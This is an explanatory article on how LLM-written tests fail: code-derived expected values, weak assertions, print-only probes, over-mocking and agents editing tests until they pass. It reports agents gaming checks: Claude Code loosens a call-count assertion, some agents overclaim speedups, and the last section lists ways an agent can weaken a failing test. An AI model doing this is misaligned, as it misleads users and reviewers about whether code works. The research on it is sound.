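For Claude Haiku 4.5, line coverage was 97.3 percent when the model saw only the task and 97.5 percent when it also saw the code. Coverage was lower when the models saw only the code, and for GPT-5-mini it fell to 83 percent. Adding the task brought it back to 97 percent, but without a significant gain in fault detection. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) leaves open whether higher coverage of faulty code could help, since executing more of a program could trigger more faults even if many assertions are wrong. This experiment had little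 room for such an effect, because coverage was about 95 percent or higher in every condition except code alone.

### Why better prompting did not help

The three prompting techniques in the table all let the model see the code, and none brought detection close to the level of tests written from the task alone. In the first, the model summarises the code before writing tests. In the second, it reasons step by step about what the program should do and which cases to test. In the third, it writes the tests, answers questions meant to uncover mistakes, and corrects any it finds.

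The discount function suggests why. An accurate summary of the faulty code would be "returns 10 percent of the total for orders of 100 dollars or more, and otherwise 0". This sounds like a specification, but it omits the cap. Step-by-step reasoning can become a careful trace of the code, which produces the incorrect 40 more reliably than a quick guess would. If a model then checks its expected value against the same code, 40 passes.

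Warning the model that the code might be buggy does not seem to be enough either. In the 2024 experiments on judging assertions, Konstantinou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini this warning, and it still based its judgments mostly on the code.

In the 2026 study, vague task descriptions did less harm than faulty code. The study repeated its experiment on MBPP with three weakened versions of each description. On average, tests written from these alone still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written from the original description together with the faulty program. Some models did better with the weakened descriptions than with the originals. But MBPP consists of common exercises, so a model can often guess the intended behavior from a vague description. It could not guess a 30-dollar cap that the request leaves out, so unclear requirements remain a separate problem.

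### Larger programs and stronger models

Most of these tasks are short exercises, which may be unusually easy to trace. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) therefore used 318 methods with real bugs from 17 open-source Java projects. They tested 11 models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4. Each model wrote tests for the buggy version of a method and, separately, for the developers' fixed version.

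With the buggy code in the prompt, 3.84 percent of the tests were fault-enforcing and 2.98 percent were fault-revealing. With the fixed code, the figures were 0.46 and 8.51 percent. The expected values followed whichever version the model saw. The fixed code is not available in practice, as the researchers point out, so the comparison shows how strongly code influences tests, not what a better method could achieve. The percentages are low because most tests either did not reach the bug or failed for other reasons. Zhao and colleagues criticise Huang and colleagues for treating every test that passes on faulty code as a sign that the model was misled. In Zhao and colleagues' data, 94 percent of such tests also passed on the fixed code, so they missed the bug but their expected values were not wrong.

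One method compares two pieces of text and should treat `"abc"` as equal to the same letters stored in a different type of object. The buggy version returned false in that case, and a model that saw the buggy code wrote a test asserting that the result should be false.

Charoosaei and colleagues also worked with large projects and found more fault-enforcing than fault-revealing tests, but they had no group of tests written without seeing the code.

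Zhao and colleagues also measured how likely a model finds a given test when it sees one version of the code or the other. For a test T consisting of tokens t₁, t₂ and so on (the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time) and a piece of code C, they calculated

S(T, C) = (1/|T|) Σ log P(tᵢ | C, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

which is the average log probability of each token given the code and the tokens before it. With DeepSeek-V3 doing the scoring, fault-enforcing tests averaged −1.21 next to the buggy code and −1.31 next to the fixed code. That makes each token about 10 percent more probable on average, which adds up over a whole test. Fault-revealing tests moved the other way, from −1.30 next to the buggy code to −1.23 next to the fixed code. Two other scoring models gave the same pattern.

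Here, stronger models were more likely to be misled by faulty code. Models that reasoned before answering wrote more fault-enforcing tests from buggy code than models that did not (4.61 against 2.94 percent), and fewer fault-revealing ones (2.54 against 3.51 percent). The models that wrote the most fault-revealing tests from fixed code also tended to write the most fault-enforcing ones from buggy code (correlation 0.90). A model that is good at working out what code does will predict its output correctly, even when the user needs a different output.

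Research on mathematical reasoning is more encouraging, because it found that incorrect solutions mislead some models much less than others. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu et al., 2026) put incorrect solutions into the prompt and asked 11 models to check them and then solve the problem. Most models did 10 to 20 percent worse than without the incorrect solutions, even when the prompt labelled them as incorrect, and their new solutions resembled the incorrect ones in structure. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had much smaller drops. On one set of competition problems, GPT-5 fell from 87.5 to 81.7 percent, while the small model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9 to 18.8 percent.

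Both results can be right. A strong model can solve a mathematics problem again and discover that the earlier solution was wrong, but it can't calculate a shop's discount policy, so it has to choose between the code and the request. None of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026, and a newer model might choose the request more often.

### Expected values from memory

There is also evidence against the third premise. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, took programs from a public collection, changed their behaviour by editing a single line, and asked eight models to write passing tests for the changed versions. The models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, saw only the changed code, with no description of what it was for.

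Of the 119,163 tests, 23,977 failed on the changed code the model had seen, and more than 99 percent of those passed on the original program. For example, one program counted the distinct strings in its input. The researchers changed its loop to skip the last string, so it printed 9 for ten different strings. GPT-5.2 wrote a test that expected 10, the original program's output.

Haroon and colleagues treat the changed code as the new requirement, so they count such tests as failures. If the change had been a bug, the same tests would have revealed it. So a model does not always derive its expected values from the code it is shown. When the program resembles many others, the model may base them on what those programs usually do.

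This could help an agent find a mistake in a sorting function. It would not help with `discount`, because a model can't learn from other programs that this shop caps its discounts at 30 dollars. Remembering other programs might even lead the model to the wrong answer, since a function that takes 10 percent off looks ordinary without a cap.

### What hiding the code costs

Konstantinou and colleagues kept only faulty programs, so their results do not show how often an agent's tests are misleading overall. If the agent writes a correct function, expected values taken from the code are correct too. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, adding correct code to the task raised the share of correct tests from 72.4 to 73.9 percent, while adding faulty code lowered it to 47.1 percent. Someone who doesn't know whether the code is correct therefore risks losing about 25 percentage points by showing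 it, for a possible gain of 1.5. Showing the code makes more sense when it is mature, because tests written from the task and correct code detected more faulty versions than tests written from the task alone, which makes them better protection against future mistakes.

The researchers deliberately kept faults that few tests expose, so the 25 percent detection rate is probably lower than the rate for an agent's typical mistakes. Still, tests written without seeing the code missed three quarters of these faults. They may have missed some because the model misread the task the same way twice, which hiding the code cannot prevent.

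A more practical objection is that a tester needs to see some of the code to know the function's name, what arguments it takes and how to create the objects the test needs. Without this information, many tests would not run.

But none of this requires the function's body. Zhao and colleagues kept the method's signature (its name, parameters and types) and the surrounding class in the prompt, and replaced only the body with a description. They had the model write this description from the buggy code and told it not to quote the code directly. In an improved version, the model first looked for bugs and then described what the method should do.

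| What the model saw besides the surrounding class | Fault-enforcing | Fault-revealing |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Buggy code, with an instruction to look for bugs first | 3.85% | 3.06% |
| Buggy code and description | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Description written after looking for bugs | 1.91% | 4.98% |
| Neither code nor description | 1.62% | 2.52% |

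Looking for bugs or adding a description helped considerably once the code was removed, but made almost no difference while it was still there. Removing the code without putting anything in its place led to few fault-enforcing tests, but also few fault-revealing ones, because the models had to guess what the method should do.

The replacement did little harm when the code was correct. About 20 percent of the tests failed to compile, slightly fewer than when the code was shown, and line coverage rose from 71 to 75 percent. The share of tests that wrongly failed rose from 37 to 39 percent. Zhao and colleagues caution that a description of a single method may leave out important details when the method depends heavily on stored data or on other parts of a large program.

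A description written from faulty code can also inherit the fault. The researchers read the 318 improved descriptions by Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that 48 preserved the bug and 198 described the correct behaviour. A model can infer the purpose of a text comparison from its name and surroundings, but it could not infer the cap from `discount(total)`, so that description would have to come from the shop's request.

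A tester can use the code to find good inputs, as long as the expected values come from somewhere else. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, the researchers kept the inputs from tests that triggered a fault and had a model write new assertions from the task description, without showing it the faulty code. For the discount function, a tester could read the code in one step to choose orders of 99, 100 and 400 dollars, and in a separate step work out from the rule that the discounts should be 0, 10 and 30.

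A coding agent that has just written a function already has the body in its prompt, so it cannot work out the expected values in that session without seeing the code. It would have to pass the inputs, the signature and the request to a new session whose prompt does not include the code.

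## Tests with weak checks or none

A test that only asserts that `discount(400)` returns something is weak. An order of 400 dollars triggers the fault, but the check is too loose to detect it. Anyone who compares the assertion `discount(400) == 40` with the shop's rule can see that it is wrong, but the same comparison finds no mistake in the weak assertion because it contains none.

### Checks that accept both 30 and 40

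Here are four tests of the same order, from no check at all to a fairly specific one:

```python
def test_runs():
    discount(400)

def test_returns_something():
    assert discount(400) is not None

def test_returns_a_number():
    assert isinstance(discount(400), (int, float))

def test_is_close():
    assert abs(discount(400) - 30) <= 10
```

All four pass on both versions of the function. They would still catch some other faults, as a comparison with an exact check shows:

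| Check | Crash | Returns None | Returns the text "30" | Returns 0 | Returns 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assertion | caught | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| Not None | caught | caught | missed | missed | missed |
| A number | caught | caught | caught | missed | missed |
| Within 10 of 30 | caught | caught | caught | caught | missed |
| Exactly 30 | caught | caught | caught | caught | caught |

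The tolerance test has the right expected value, but it allows an error as large as the fault. Some tolerance is reasonable because computers store most decimal fractions inexactly, but a tiny fraction of a cent is enough.

A snapshot test accepts any output on its first run and saves it as the expected value. If faulty code returns 40 on that run, the test requires exactly 40 on every later run, so it fails when the code is corrected.

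The four loose tests keep passing when somebody adds the cap, so they cause no false alarm. They do harm before that change by adding to the count of passing tests and to line coverage without checking the discount's value. They are also easy to write, because nobody needs to know the right discount to assert that it is a number. To tighten them, somebody has to work out the correct value, 30.

These tests all have the same coverage, so researchers measure the strength of their checks by changing the program and seeing whether the tests fail. *Covered Is Not Checked* (2026) forces each decision in a program to go the other way, and counts the original outcome as checked only if a test then fails because of the change. For a 400-dollar order, forcing `total >= 100` to be false would make the function return 0, which would fail the tolerance test but pass the test for a number. *Beyond Coverage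 and Mutation* (2026) adds that a changed program may crash, so a test can get credit for checking a value when it didn't. Its measure therefore changes the asserted value directly.

Both methods start from the code as written, and the faulty function has no line for the cap that they could change. They would also give the assertion `discount(400) == 40` a perfect score.

### Eight categories of check

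*All Smoke, No Alarm* examined 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents opened in 2,807 GitHub projects. The researchers combined all the changes a pull request made to each test file into one patch, which gave 86,156 patches. A program then searched the added lines for the assertion patterns of common testing tools and sorted the patches into eight categories:

| Category | What the added lines contain | Example |
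|---|---|---|
| W1 | No assertion | `discount(400)` |
| W2 | Only checks that something exists | `assert discount(400) is not None` |
| W3 | Only true-or-false checks, with no value compared | `assert discount(400)` |
| W4 | Only checks of calls to mocks | a check that the code called a stand-in |
| W5 | Only snapshots | a comparison with saved output |
| S1 | Equality or another comparison of values | `assert discount(400) == 30` |
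| S2 | Checks of errors, contents or types | `assert isinstance(discount(400), float)` |
| S3 | At least two kinds of strong check | both of the above |

The five W categories count as weak, and 80.2 percent of the patches fell into them. Counting both mocks and snapshots as strong would change this figure by less than one percentage point.

A patch contains only what changed, so this result doesn't mean that 80 percent of agents' tests check nothing. If an agent moves `discount` to another module, it has to edit the import line in the test file. That line has no assertion, so the patch is classified as W1 even if the file contains twenty exact checks.

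This problem doesn't arise with new files, because the patch contains the whole file. Among new files, the share with strong checks ranged from 18 percent for OpenAI Codex to 67 percent for Claude Code. Codex opened 65 percent of the pull requests, so it dominates the overall figure. People may also have given the agents different work, so these shares don't reliably rank them. Across all patches, 18.2 percent of those for new features had strong checks, compared with 25.6 percent of those for bug fixes.

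The data run from December 2024 to July 2025, and the agents have changed a great deal since then. The pattern matching also makes mistakes. In a sample of 384 patches, its category matched the human readers' 86.7 percent of the time.

The strong categories have the opposite weakness, because they include checks that accept a wrong value. A check that the discount is a number counts as S2, although it accepts 40. Both `discount(400) > 0` and `discount(400) == 40` count as S1. According to the study, an S1 patch contains a comparison, but it may not be the right one. The categories describe the form of a check, and checking whether the value is correct requires the shop's rule.

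Newer data look better for agents. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) studied 114,134 pull requests merged into 391 Java projects between January 2025 and April 2026. Of the test methods added in pull requests with agent involvement, 6.4 percent had no explicit check, compared with 10.6 percent in the others. Part of the gap may exist because the study ignored checks inside helper functions, which people used somewhat more often. The study also examined whole test methods in merged work, so the 6.4 percent and the 80.2 percent measure different things.

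In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) rated 85.4 percent of the agents' individual Python assertions as strong, compared with 88.1 percent of the humans'. They concede that this comparison is invalid because their program could not read the plain `assert` statements that many Python projects use.

### Correct checks that miss most faults

A test suite can be weak even when its assertions are exact and correct. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents detailed specifications of 165 applications, without the code, and asked for complete test suites. They had prepared an average of 74 faulty versions per application, each violating one requirement. Of the tests written by the best agent, Claude Opus 5, 96.1 percent passed on the reference version, but its suites caught only 55.5 percent of the faults. The corresponding figures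 for GPT-6 Astra were 94.3 and 50.1 percent.

One specification required a command to accept several files, and the faulty version ignored the second. A test written by GPT-5.6 Sol supplied only one file, so it could not detect the fault. An agent that tests discounts only on orders of 50, 100 and 200 dollars likewise leaves out inputs that could reveal a fault.

Letting the agents run the reference program did not improve their scores, even though they could then look up any correct output. The problem was therefore that they thought of too few cases to test, which better assertions would not have fixed.

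### Printing instead of checking

Agents also write tests for their own use, many of which never reach a pull request. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. In 3,000 of the runs, six models worked through the issues with a simple agent program whose prompt recommended testing edge cases and left the rest to the model.

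The researchers counted the assertions in the test files and the print statements that displayed a value from the running program rather than fixed text.

| Model | Tasks with new test files | Issues solved | Assertions | Printed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% | 2,159 | 8,462 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% | 466 | 1,382 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% | not analysed | not analysed |
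| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% | 1,527 | 9,758 |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% | 3,115 | 16,885 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% | 1,529 | 7,709 |

Overall, the models' tests had five printed values for every assertion. More than half of the assertions required an exact value, so missing checks were a bigger problem here than loose ones.

GPT-5.2 wrote test files in only 12 of the 500 tasks and still solved nearly as many issues as the leading model. It may have tested its code in other ways, since the count includes only new Python files with names that mark them as tests. It excludes short checks typed on the command line and runs of the project's existing tests.

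In the other 2,000 runs, Chen and colleagues changed the prompt. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file, and told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner to write none. GPT-5.2 began writing test files in 93 percent of the tasks and solved 359 issues, as many as before. Gemini solved 5 fewer, Kimi 13 fewer and DeepSeek 9 fewer. None of these differences in issues solved was statistically significant, but Kimi used 49 percent fewer input tokens.

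These results don't show that the tests were useless. For Kimi, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Each model tried each issue only once per prompt, and all could still run the project's own tests. But if new test files had been catching many of the agents' mistakes, asking GPT-5.2 to write more test files should have improved its results.

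### When a probe becomes misleading evidence

These files can be defended as probes that an agent writes to find out what a program does. Programmers do the same when they add a print statement to unfamiliar code. Chen and colleagues also link the printed values to understanding the program, but they did not trace which outputs led an agent to change its next edit.

A probe can expose the missing cap. If an agent runs `print(discount(400))`, sees 40 and checks it against the rule, it will find that the answer should be 30. The model is then the oracle, as a person reading the output would be. The probe is better than an assertion that expects 40 because it leaves open whether 40 is correct.

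A script that only prints its result finishes without an error whether the number is 30 or 40, so a successful run doesn't show that the result is correct. If the agent then reports that its tests pass, the user will assume that something compared the discount with the rule. A pass is just as misleading if the file stays in the project as a test. Nobody reads its output on later runs, and pytest, a widely used Python testing tool, hides what passing tests print by default.

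A passing self-test is poor evidence that code is correct, even if the test has assertions. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) found that, among runs that used the same simple agent program and passed a self-test, 25 to 34 percent passed it on a wrong patch. *FeatureArc* (2026) had ten agents extend software in several stages and judged each stage with hidden tests. In 73.8 percent of the stages, the agent's last test of its own work passed. Only 52.7 percent of those stages also passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4 percent of all stages. Loose checks are only one possible reason, since agents also misread specifications and overlooked cases.

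An agent can turn a probe into a check by adding an expected value. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) recommends assertions instead of printed output that the agent inspects. An agent could follow that advice by writing `assert discount(400) == 40`, even if it copied the 40 from its code's output. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) uses a prompt that also requires the agent to derive the correct result from the issue before looking again at what its patch produces, and then to write a temporary script that asserts that result. The prompt warns the agent not to "read the expected answer off what the current code returns".

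### Performance fixes that their tests cannot confirm

A test can be correct and still provide no evidence that the change it accompanies worked. A performance fix, for example, should make a program faster without altering its results, so a test that checks only the results should pass both before and after the fix. Such a test can show that the fix broke something, but it doesn't measure speed.

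In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) identified 1,262 performance fixes by six agents. About 37 percent changed a test, but only 11 percent included a performance test or benchmark. The researchers re-ran 30 merged fixes that had changed tests. Nine brought no significant improvement or made the program slower, and another three improved it by less than the agent had claimed. They had picked fixes that were easy to re-run, which may overstate the failure rate.

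The accompanying tests could rarely have revealed this. They ran on the unfixed code in 28 of the 30 cases, and in 17 of those they passed there too. They failed for a performance-related reason in only 2 of the 30.

Even a test that measures time can be too loose. In one project, Copilot added a test requiring a function to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. The old code needed about 41 microseconds, so it could have become 2,000 times slower and still passed. In another project, Devin reported cutting a calculation from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds and added a limit of 2 seconds. That test would catch a return to the old code, but it would miss a later change that made the new code 20 times slower.

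Time limits need some slack because speed varies between machines and runs. Qi and colleagues recommend using a performance test with a realistically sized workload and having a reviewer read its assertions.

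## Mocks and tests that cannot fail

A test can have an exact assertion and the right expected value and still miss a fault if the faulty code never runs. This happens when the test replaces that code with a stand-in, called a test double or, more loosely, a mock.

### Why tests use stand-ins

Suppose the shop charges cards through an outside payment service. A test that called the real service would cost money on every run and fail whenever the network did. *Test Doubles*, a chapter by Trenk and Bly on testing at Google, gives two more reasons to use a stand-in. The real component may be slow, or the test may need a rare error, which a stand-in can produce on demand.

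There are five common kinds of test double. In *XUnit patterns*, Batchelder (2007) quotes the programmer Martin Fowler's definitions of four of them, and the fifth is the spy.

| Kind | What it does | Example for the payment service |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy | Fills a parameter that the test never uses | an empty object |
| Stub | Returns fixed answers | accepts every card |
| Spy | Also records how the code called it | accepts every card and keeps a list of charges |
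| Mock | Has expectations about calls and fails the test if the code doesn't meet them | requires one charge of 370 dollars |
| Fake | Works, but in a simplified way | keeps account balances in memory |

Authors disagree about what to call the five kinds of test double, and in everyday use "mock" covers all of them. *Mocks, Fakes, Stubs and Dummies*, a reference page on these terms, lists other writers who call a stub a fake, a dummy or a mock. The Clean Code Blog (2014) separates fakes, which have business behaviour, from the other four kinds, which have none.

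Some faults are hard to catch without a mock. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment function that should retry when the service times out, up to three attempts in all. A faulty version keeps calling the service after an attempt succeeds. It returns the right result, so a check of the result passes, but it authorises the payment twice. The paper's test replaces the service with a mock that times out once and then succeeds, and it requires exactly two calls. The faulty version makes three, so the test fails.

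### What over-mocking replaces

A test is over-mocked if it replaces the code it is supposed to check, or a component that could have run in the test without trouble. The number of mocks doesn't matter. Even a single mock can make a test worthless, but a test of payment retries can reasonably replace the payment service, the clock and the email server. Trenk and Bly prefer the real component if it is fast, gives the same result every time and has simple dependencies. The `discount` function meets all three conditions.

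Suppose the shop's `checkout` function subtracts the discount from the total, and an agent writes four tests:

```python
# shop.py also contains the faulty discount function
def checkout(total):
    return total - discount(total)

# test_shop.py
from unittest.mock import patch
import shop

def test_subtraction():
    with patch("shop.discount", return_value=30):
        assert shop.checkout(400) == 370

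def test_cap():
    with patch("shop.discount", return_value=30):
        assert shop.discount(400) == 30

def test_call():
    with patch("shop.discount", return_value=30) as stand_in:
        shop.checkout(400)
        stand_in.assert_called_once()

def test_formula():
    total = 400
    assert shop.discount(total) == total / 10
```

In the first three, `patch` temporarily replaces `discount` with a stand-in that always returns 30. All four tests pass on the faulty code. To see what they check, ask which change to the code would make each one fail:

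| Change to the faulty code | `test_subtraction` | `test_cap` | `test_call` | `test_formula` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `checkout` adds the discount | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| `checkout` never calls `discount` | fails | passes | fails | passes |
| `discount` always returns 0 | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Somebody adds the missing cap | passes | passes | passes | fails |

`test_subtraction` is a sound test of the subtraction, but it doesn't test the cap. The stand-in supplies the 30, and nothing compares it with the real function's output. The test looks as if it covers the cap because 30 is the correct discount under the shop's rule. Without the `patch` line, `checkout(400)` would return 360, and the same assertion would reveal the fault.

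`test_cap` is tautological, meaning that it passes whatever the code under test does. It sets the stand-in to return 30 and then checks that the stand-in returned 30. Only deleting or renaming `discount` would make it fail, because `patch` raises an error when there is nothing to replace. The fault is easy to see in two lines, but harder to see when a setup function at the top of a long file does the replacement. The name `test_cap` in a list of passing tests also suggests that somebody has checked the cap.

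`test_call` shows only that `checkout` called `discount`. Trenk and Bly give a similar example of a test that replaces two sorting algorithms with stand-ins and checks that the program called one of them. The stand-ins cannot sort, so the test cannot check whether the program sorts correctly. Trenk and Bly recommend checking calls mainly when a function has an effect outside the program, such as sending an email, or when the number of calls matters, as it does for payments. `discount` only returns a number, so a test can check the price instead.

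`test_formula` has no mock. It calculates the expected value with the formula from the production code, so that value is uncapped too, as it would be if copied from the output. It is the only fault-enforcing test of the four, and it fails when somebody adds the cap. If the agent had taken the formula from the request, `min(total / 10, 30)`, the test would have revealed the fault. A test that calls the production function again to get its expected value is tautological, because both sides of the comparison change together.

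Coverage can expose the first three tests, because replaced code does not run. If the project had no other tests, a coverage report would show that no test executed the body of `discount`. But a single weak test of the real function would hide this gap. In an example from *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025), tests of a date checker executed every line and branch but detected only 4 percent of the small faults deliberately put into the code.

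### How often agents add mocks

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, analysed 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 TypeScript, JavaScript and Python repositories with configuration files for coding agents. They attributed 48,563 commits to agents because the author or co-author field named one. Agents changed test files in 23 percent of their commits, compared with 13 percent for other commits. Among the commits that changed tests, 36 percent of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26 percent of the others.

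Part of this gap comes from differences between projects, so Hora and Robbes also compared agents with other authors in the same repository. In 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 36 percent for agents and 28 percent for others, which they classify as a small effect. In 282 repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the medians were 27 and 24 percent, a negligible effect.

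Agents also used a narrower range of test doubles. In the 496 repositories where agents had added mocks, they had used something called a fake in 32 percent and a spy in 33 percent, compared with 57 and 51 percent for other authors. This comparison favours the other authors because they had usually made more commits, and a repository counts if a group used a given kind even once. The names are also unreliable, since many programmers call every stand-in a mock.

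The study does not show that agents' tests are over-mocked. Its program searched the added lines for new names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". In a manual check of 100 commits, the program was right in 94, but the check did not cover whether a mock was justified. A stand-in for a payment service counts the same as the one in `test_cap`, and a commit counts the same whether it adds one mock or fifty. Agents may also have worked more often on code that calls outside services. Agent work that a programmer committed without crediting the agent counts as human work.

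An earlier experiment, which Hora and Robbes cite, compared GPT-4o with the developers of Apache Dubbo, a Java project, on the same decisions about which dependencies to mock. GPT-4o chose to mock more of them than the developers had. This comes closer to measuring over-mocking, but the experiment covers only one project and an old model.

### Why a mock is the easy choice

Developers often use mocks because the real component is hard to run. Ning and colleagues cite a study by Spadini and colleagues which found that in 83 percent of the test cases with mocks, developers used the mock because a dependency was hard to set up, unreliable or unavailable. An agent in an isolated container may have no network connection, database or password for the payment service, and a mock lets it test the code without them. The test runs in milliseconds and passes as soon as the mock returns whatever the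 assertion requires, which gives the agent a reason to stop.

According to Trenk and Bly, Google's engineers took up mocking tools enthusiastically because the tools made tests so easy to write. Several years later, the engineers found that those tests needed constant maintenance and rarely caught bugs. Hora and Robbes suspect that agents also add mocks because they make tests easy to write, but they did not test this explanation.

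### When a mock contains a false belief

A stub reflects its author's assumptions about another component. Suppose `discount` becomes a separate service, run by another team, that returns the discount in cents. An agent that assumes dollars writes a stub that returns 30, and the assertion `checkout(400) == 370` passes. In production the service returns 3000, and `checkout` calculates a price of minus 2,600 dollars. Each component may be correct by itself, but the test cannot find the mistake because the stub is built on the agent's assumption.

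Ning and colleagues measured how well models write mocks. They took test suites for 165 Java and Python methods, removed the mock objects, their return values and the checks on calls, and asked models to restore them. The three agents they tested, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, all used DeepSeek-v4-pro. On the Java tasks, that model produced passing tests 44 percent of the time on its own and 71 to 89 percent of the time when used in the agents.

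The agents' tests passed more often, but they were no better at catching faults than the tests the model wrote alone. The researchers introduced faults into the calls between components, such as a repeated call or a wrong argument, and kept only the faults that the original checks on those calls detected. The agents' passing Java tests caught 60 to 71 percent of these faults, compared with 69 percent for the model alone.

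In one task from Zipkin, a program that traces requests through a system, the original test required exactly two calls to a method. Claude Code first wrote a check for one call, which failed, and then changed it to "at least once". The new test passed, but it could no longer detect extra calls, such as the repeated authorisation in the payment example.

Return values were the hardest part of a stub to restore. The code under test shows which method it calls but not what the real component would return, and error messages from failed runs rarely show this either. These results may understate how well agents do in ordinary work, because the researchers removed the source code of the replaced components, which an agent can often read. Their score also counts any return value that differs from the original as a mismatch, even if it would serve the test equally well.

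### Real components, fakes and contract tests

The simplest remedy is to remove the mock. For `discount`, this has no drawback and lets `test_subtraction` reveal the fault. When the real component is unsuitable, Trenk and Bly recommend a fake written and maintained by the team that owns the real component. In *tl;dw*, his notes on a conference talk, Batchelder describes a team that adopted a similar practice. The team kept a small shared collection of fakes, each a full in-memory version of the component it replaced, and tested whole user tasks on the complete system.

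A fake can also be wrong, or become outdated when the real component changes. A contract test guards against this by running the same checks on both:

```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("service", [FakePricing(), RealPricing()])
def test_discount_contract(service):
    assert service.discount(400) == 30
```

If the real service returns 3000 cents, or 40 dollars because the cap is missing, the fake passes the contract test and the real service fails it. Only the team that owns the real service needs to run the slow test against it. But somebody still has to take the contract test's expected value from the rule. If an agent reads the faulty code and then writes both the fake and the contract test, all three may contain the same wrong value of 40 dollars.

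Existing mocks can supply expected values for tests of the real code. *Improving LLM-Driven Test Generation by Learning from Mocking Information* (2026) describes a tool that collects the return values developers gave to mocks of a class and has a model use them to test the real class. From `test_subtraction`, the tool could take 30 as the expected result of `discount(400)`, and the resulting test would fail on the faulty function. This works only if the developer who wrote the mock got the value from somewhere other than the code. The tool also shows the model the full source of the class, which in other experiments made expected values more likely to match the code's own output.

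### Telling agents when to mock

Hora and Robbes recommend putting rules about mocking into the project files that agents read at the start of a session, such as `CLAUDE.md`. Few projects do so. In October 2025 GitHub had about 112,000 files with that name, of which 102,000 mentioned tests and 13,000 mentioned mocks.

It is unclear whether such rules work. The browser-use project, a tool that lets agents operate a web browser, tells coding agents, "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects", with the language model as the only exception. Hora and Robbes found five commits there in which agents had added mocks. Three mocked the language model, and the other two seemed to break the rule. Nobody knows how many such commits there would have been without the rule, so the small number doesn't show that the rule works.

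Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied project instructions of all kinds. They had a model write a small program for each instruction to check whether agents' later commits complied with it. Across 2,053 instructions, average compliance was 59.8 percent. For 54.4 percent of the instructions, agents complied in every commit where the instruction applied, and for 37.3 percent, they never did. For the 270 instructions about testing, average compliance was 49.2 percent. Voria and colleagues give no separate figure for mocking.

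These numbers are rough. Half of the instructions applied to three commits or fewer, and only 71 percent of the 94 checking programs that the researchers inspected implemented their instruction correctly. The study also had no comparison group without the instructions, so the agents might have done some of what the instructions asked even without them.

Work by Gloaguen and colleagues, cited by Voria and colleagues, gives better evidence that project files change agents' behaviour. Agents used tools named in such a file far more often than tools it did not name. An instruction like "use the real `discount`, and replace the payment service with `FakePayments`" may therefore work better than a general warning against too many mocks. It also allows the payment retry test, which a total ban on mocks would rule out.

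A project can enforce part of such a rule without relying on the agent. A script that rejects any test containing `patch("shop.discount")` would catch the first three tests but not `test_formula`, which has no mock.

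## Editing tests so that they pass

Suppose a project already contains the good test, `assert discount(400) == 30`, and it fails because the function returns 40. A coding agent can add the missing cap to the function or edit the test. Test weakening means changing a test that exposed a discrepancy so that it no longer does, even though the requirement hasn't changed. An agent that edits the test because it believes 40 is the right discount is still weakening it.

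### Five ways to weaken one test

| Edit | The test afterwards | Once somebody adds the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Change the expected value | `assert discount(400) == 40` | fails |
| Remove the assertion | `discount(400)` | passes |
| Widen the tolerance | `assert abs(discount(400) - 30) <= 10` | passes |
| Skip the test | the original test with a skip marker | does not run |
| Regenerate a snapshot | saved output changes from 30 to 40 | fails |

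A coding agent can edit a test so that it no longer fails on faulty code. If the agent changes the expected value or regenerates the snapshot to match the faulty output, the test will fail when someone fixes the code. Removing the assertion or widening the tolerance leaves a weak test. Skipping the test is the easiest edit to notice and undo, because the test keeps its correct expected value and most testing tools report how many tests they skipped.

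Snapshots are easy to regenerate in bulk. In the performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied, 85 percent of the test files that Codex touched were existing files it had modified. Most of these were regenerated snapshots in a single project, where one fix touched 107 test files. The new output may well have been right, but few reviewers would check 107 files against the requirements.

### When changing a test is right

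If the shop raises the cap from 30 to 50 dollars, an order of 400 dollars should get 40 dollars off. The agent then has to change 30 to 40 in the test. This is the same edit as in the first row of the table, so no one can tell from the changed line alone whether the agent is maintaining the test or weakening it.

A test can also be wrong from the start, like `discount(50) == 5`, or need repair for reasons unrelated to its expected value. If every order must now have a date, a test that creates an order without one will crash. Adding the date is a repair, because the test can still detect a wrong discount. Deleting a test's only assertion when it fails would also make the test pass, but the test could then detect only crashes.

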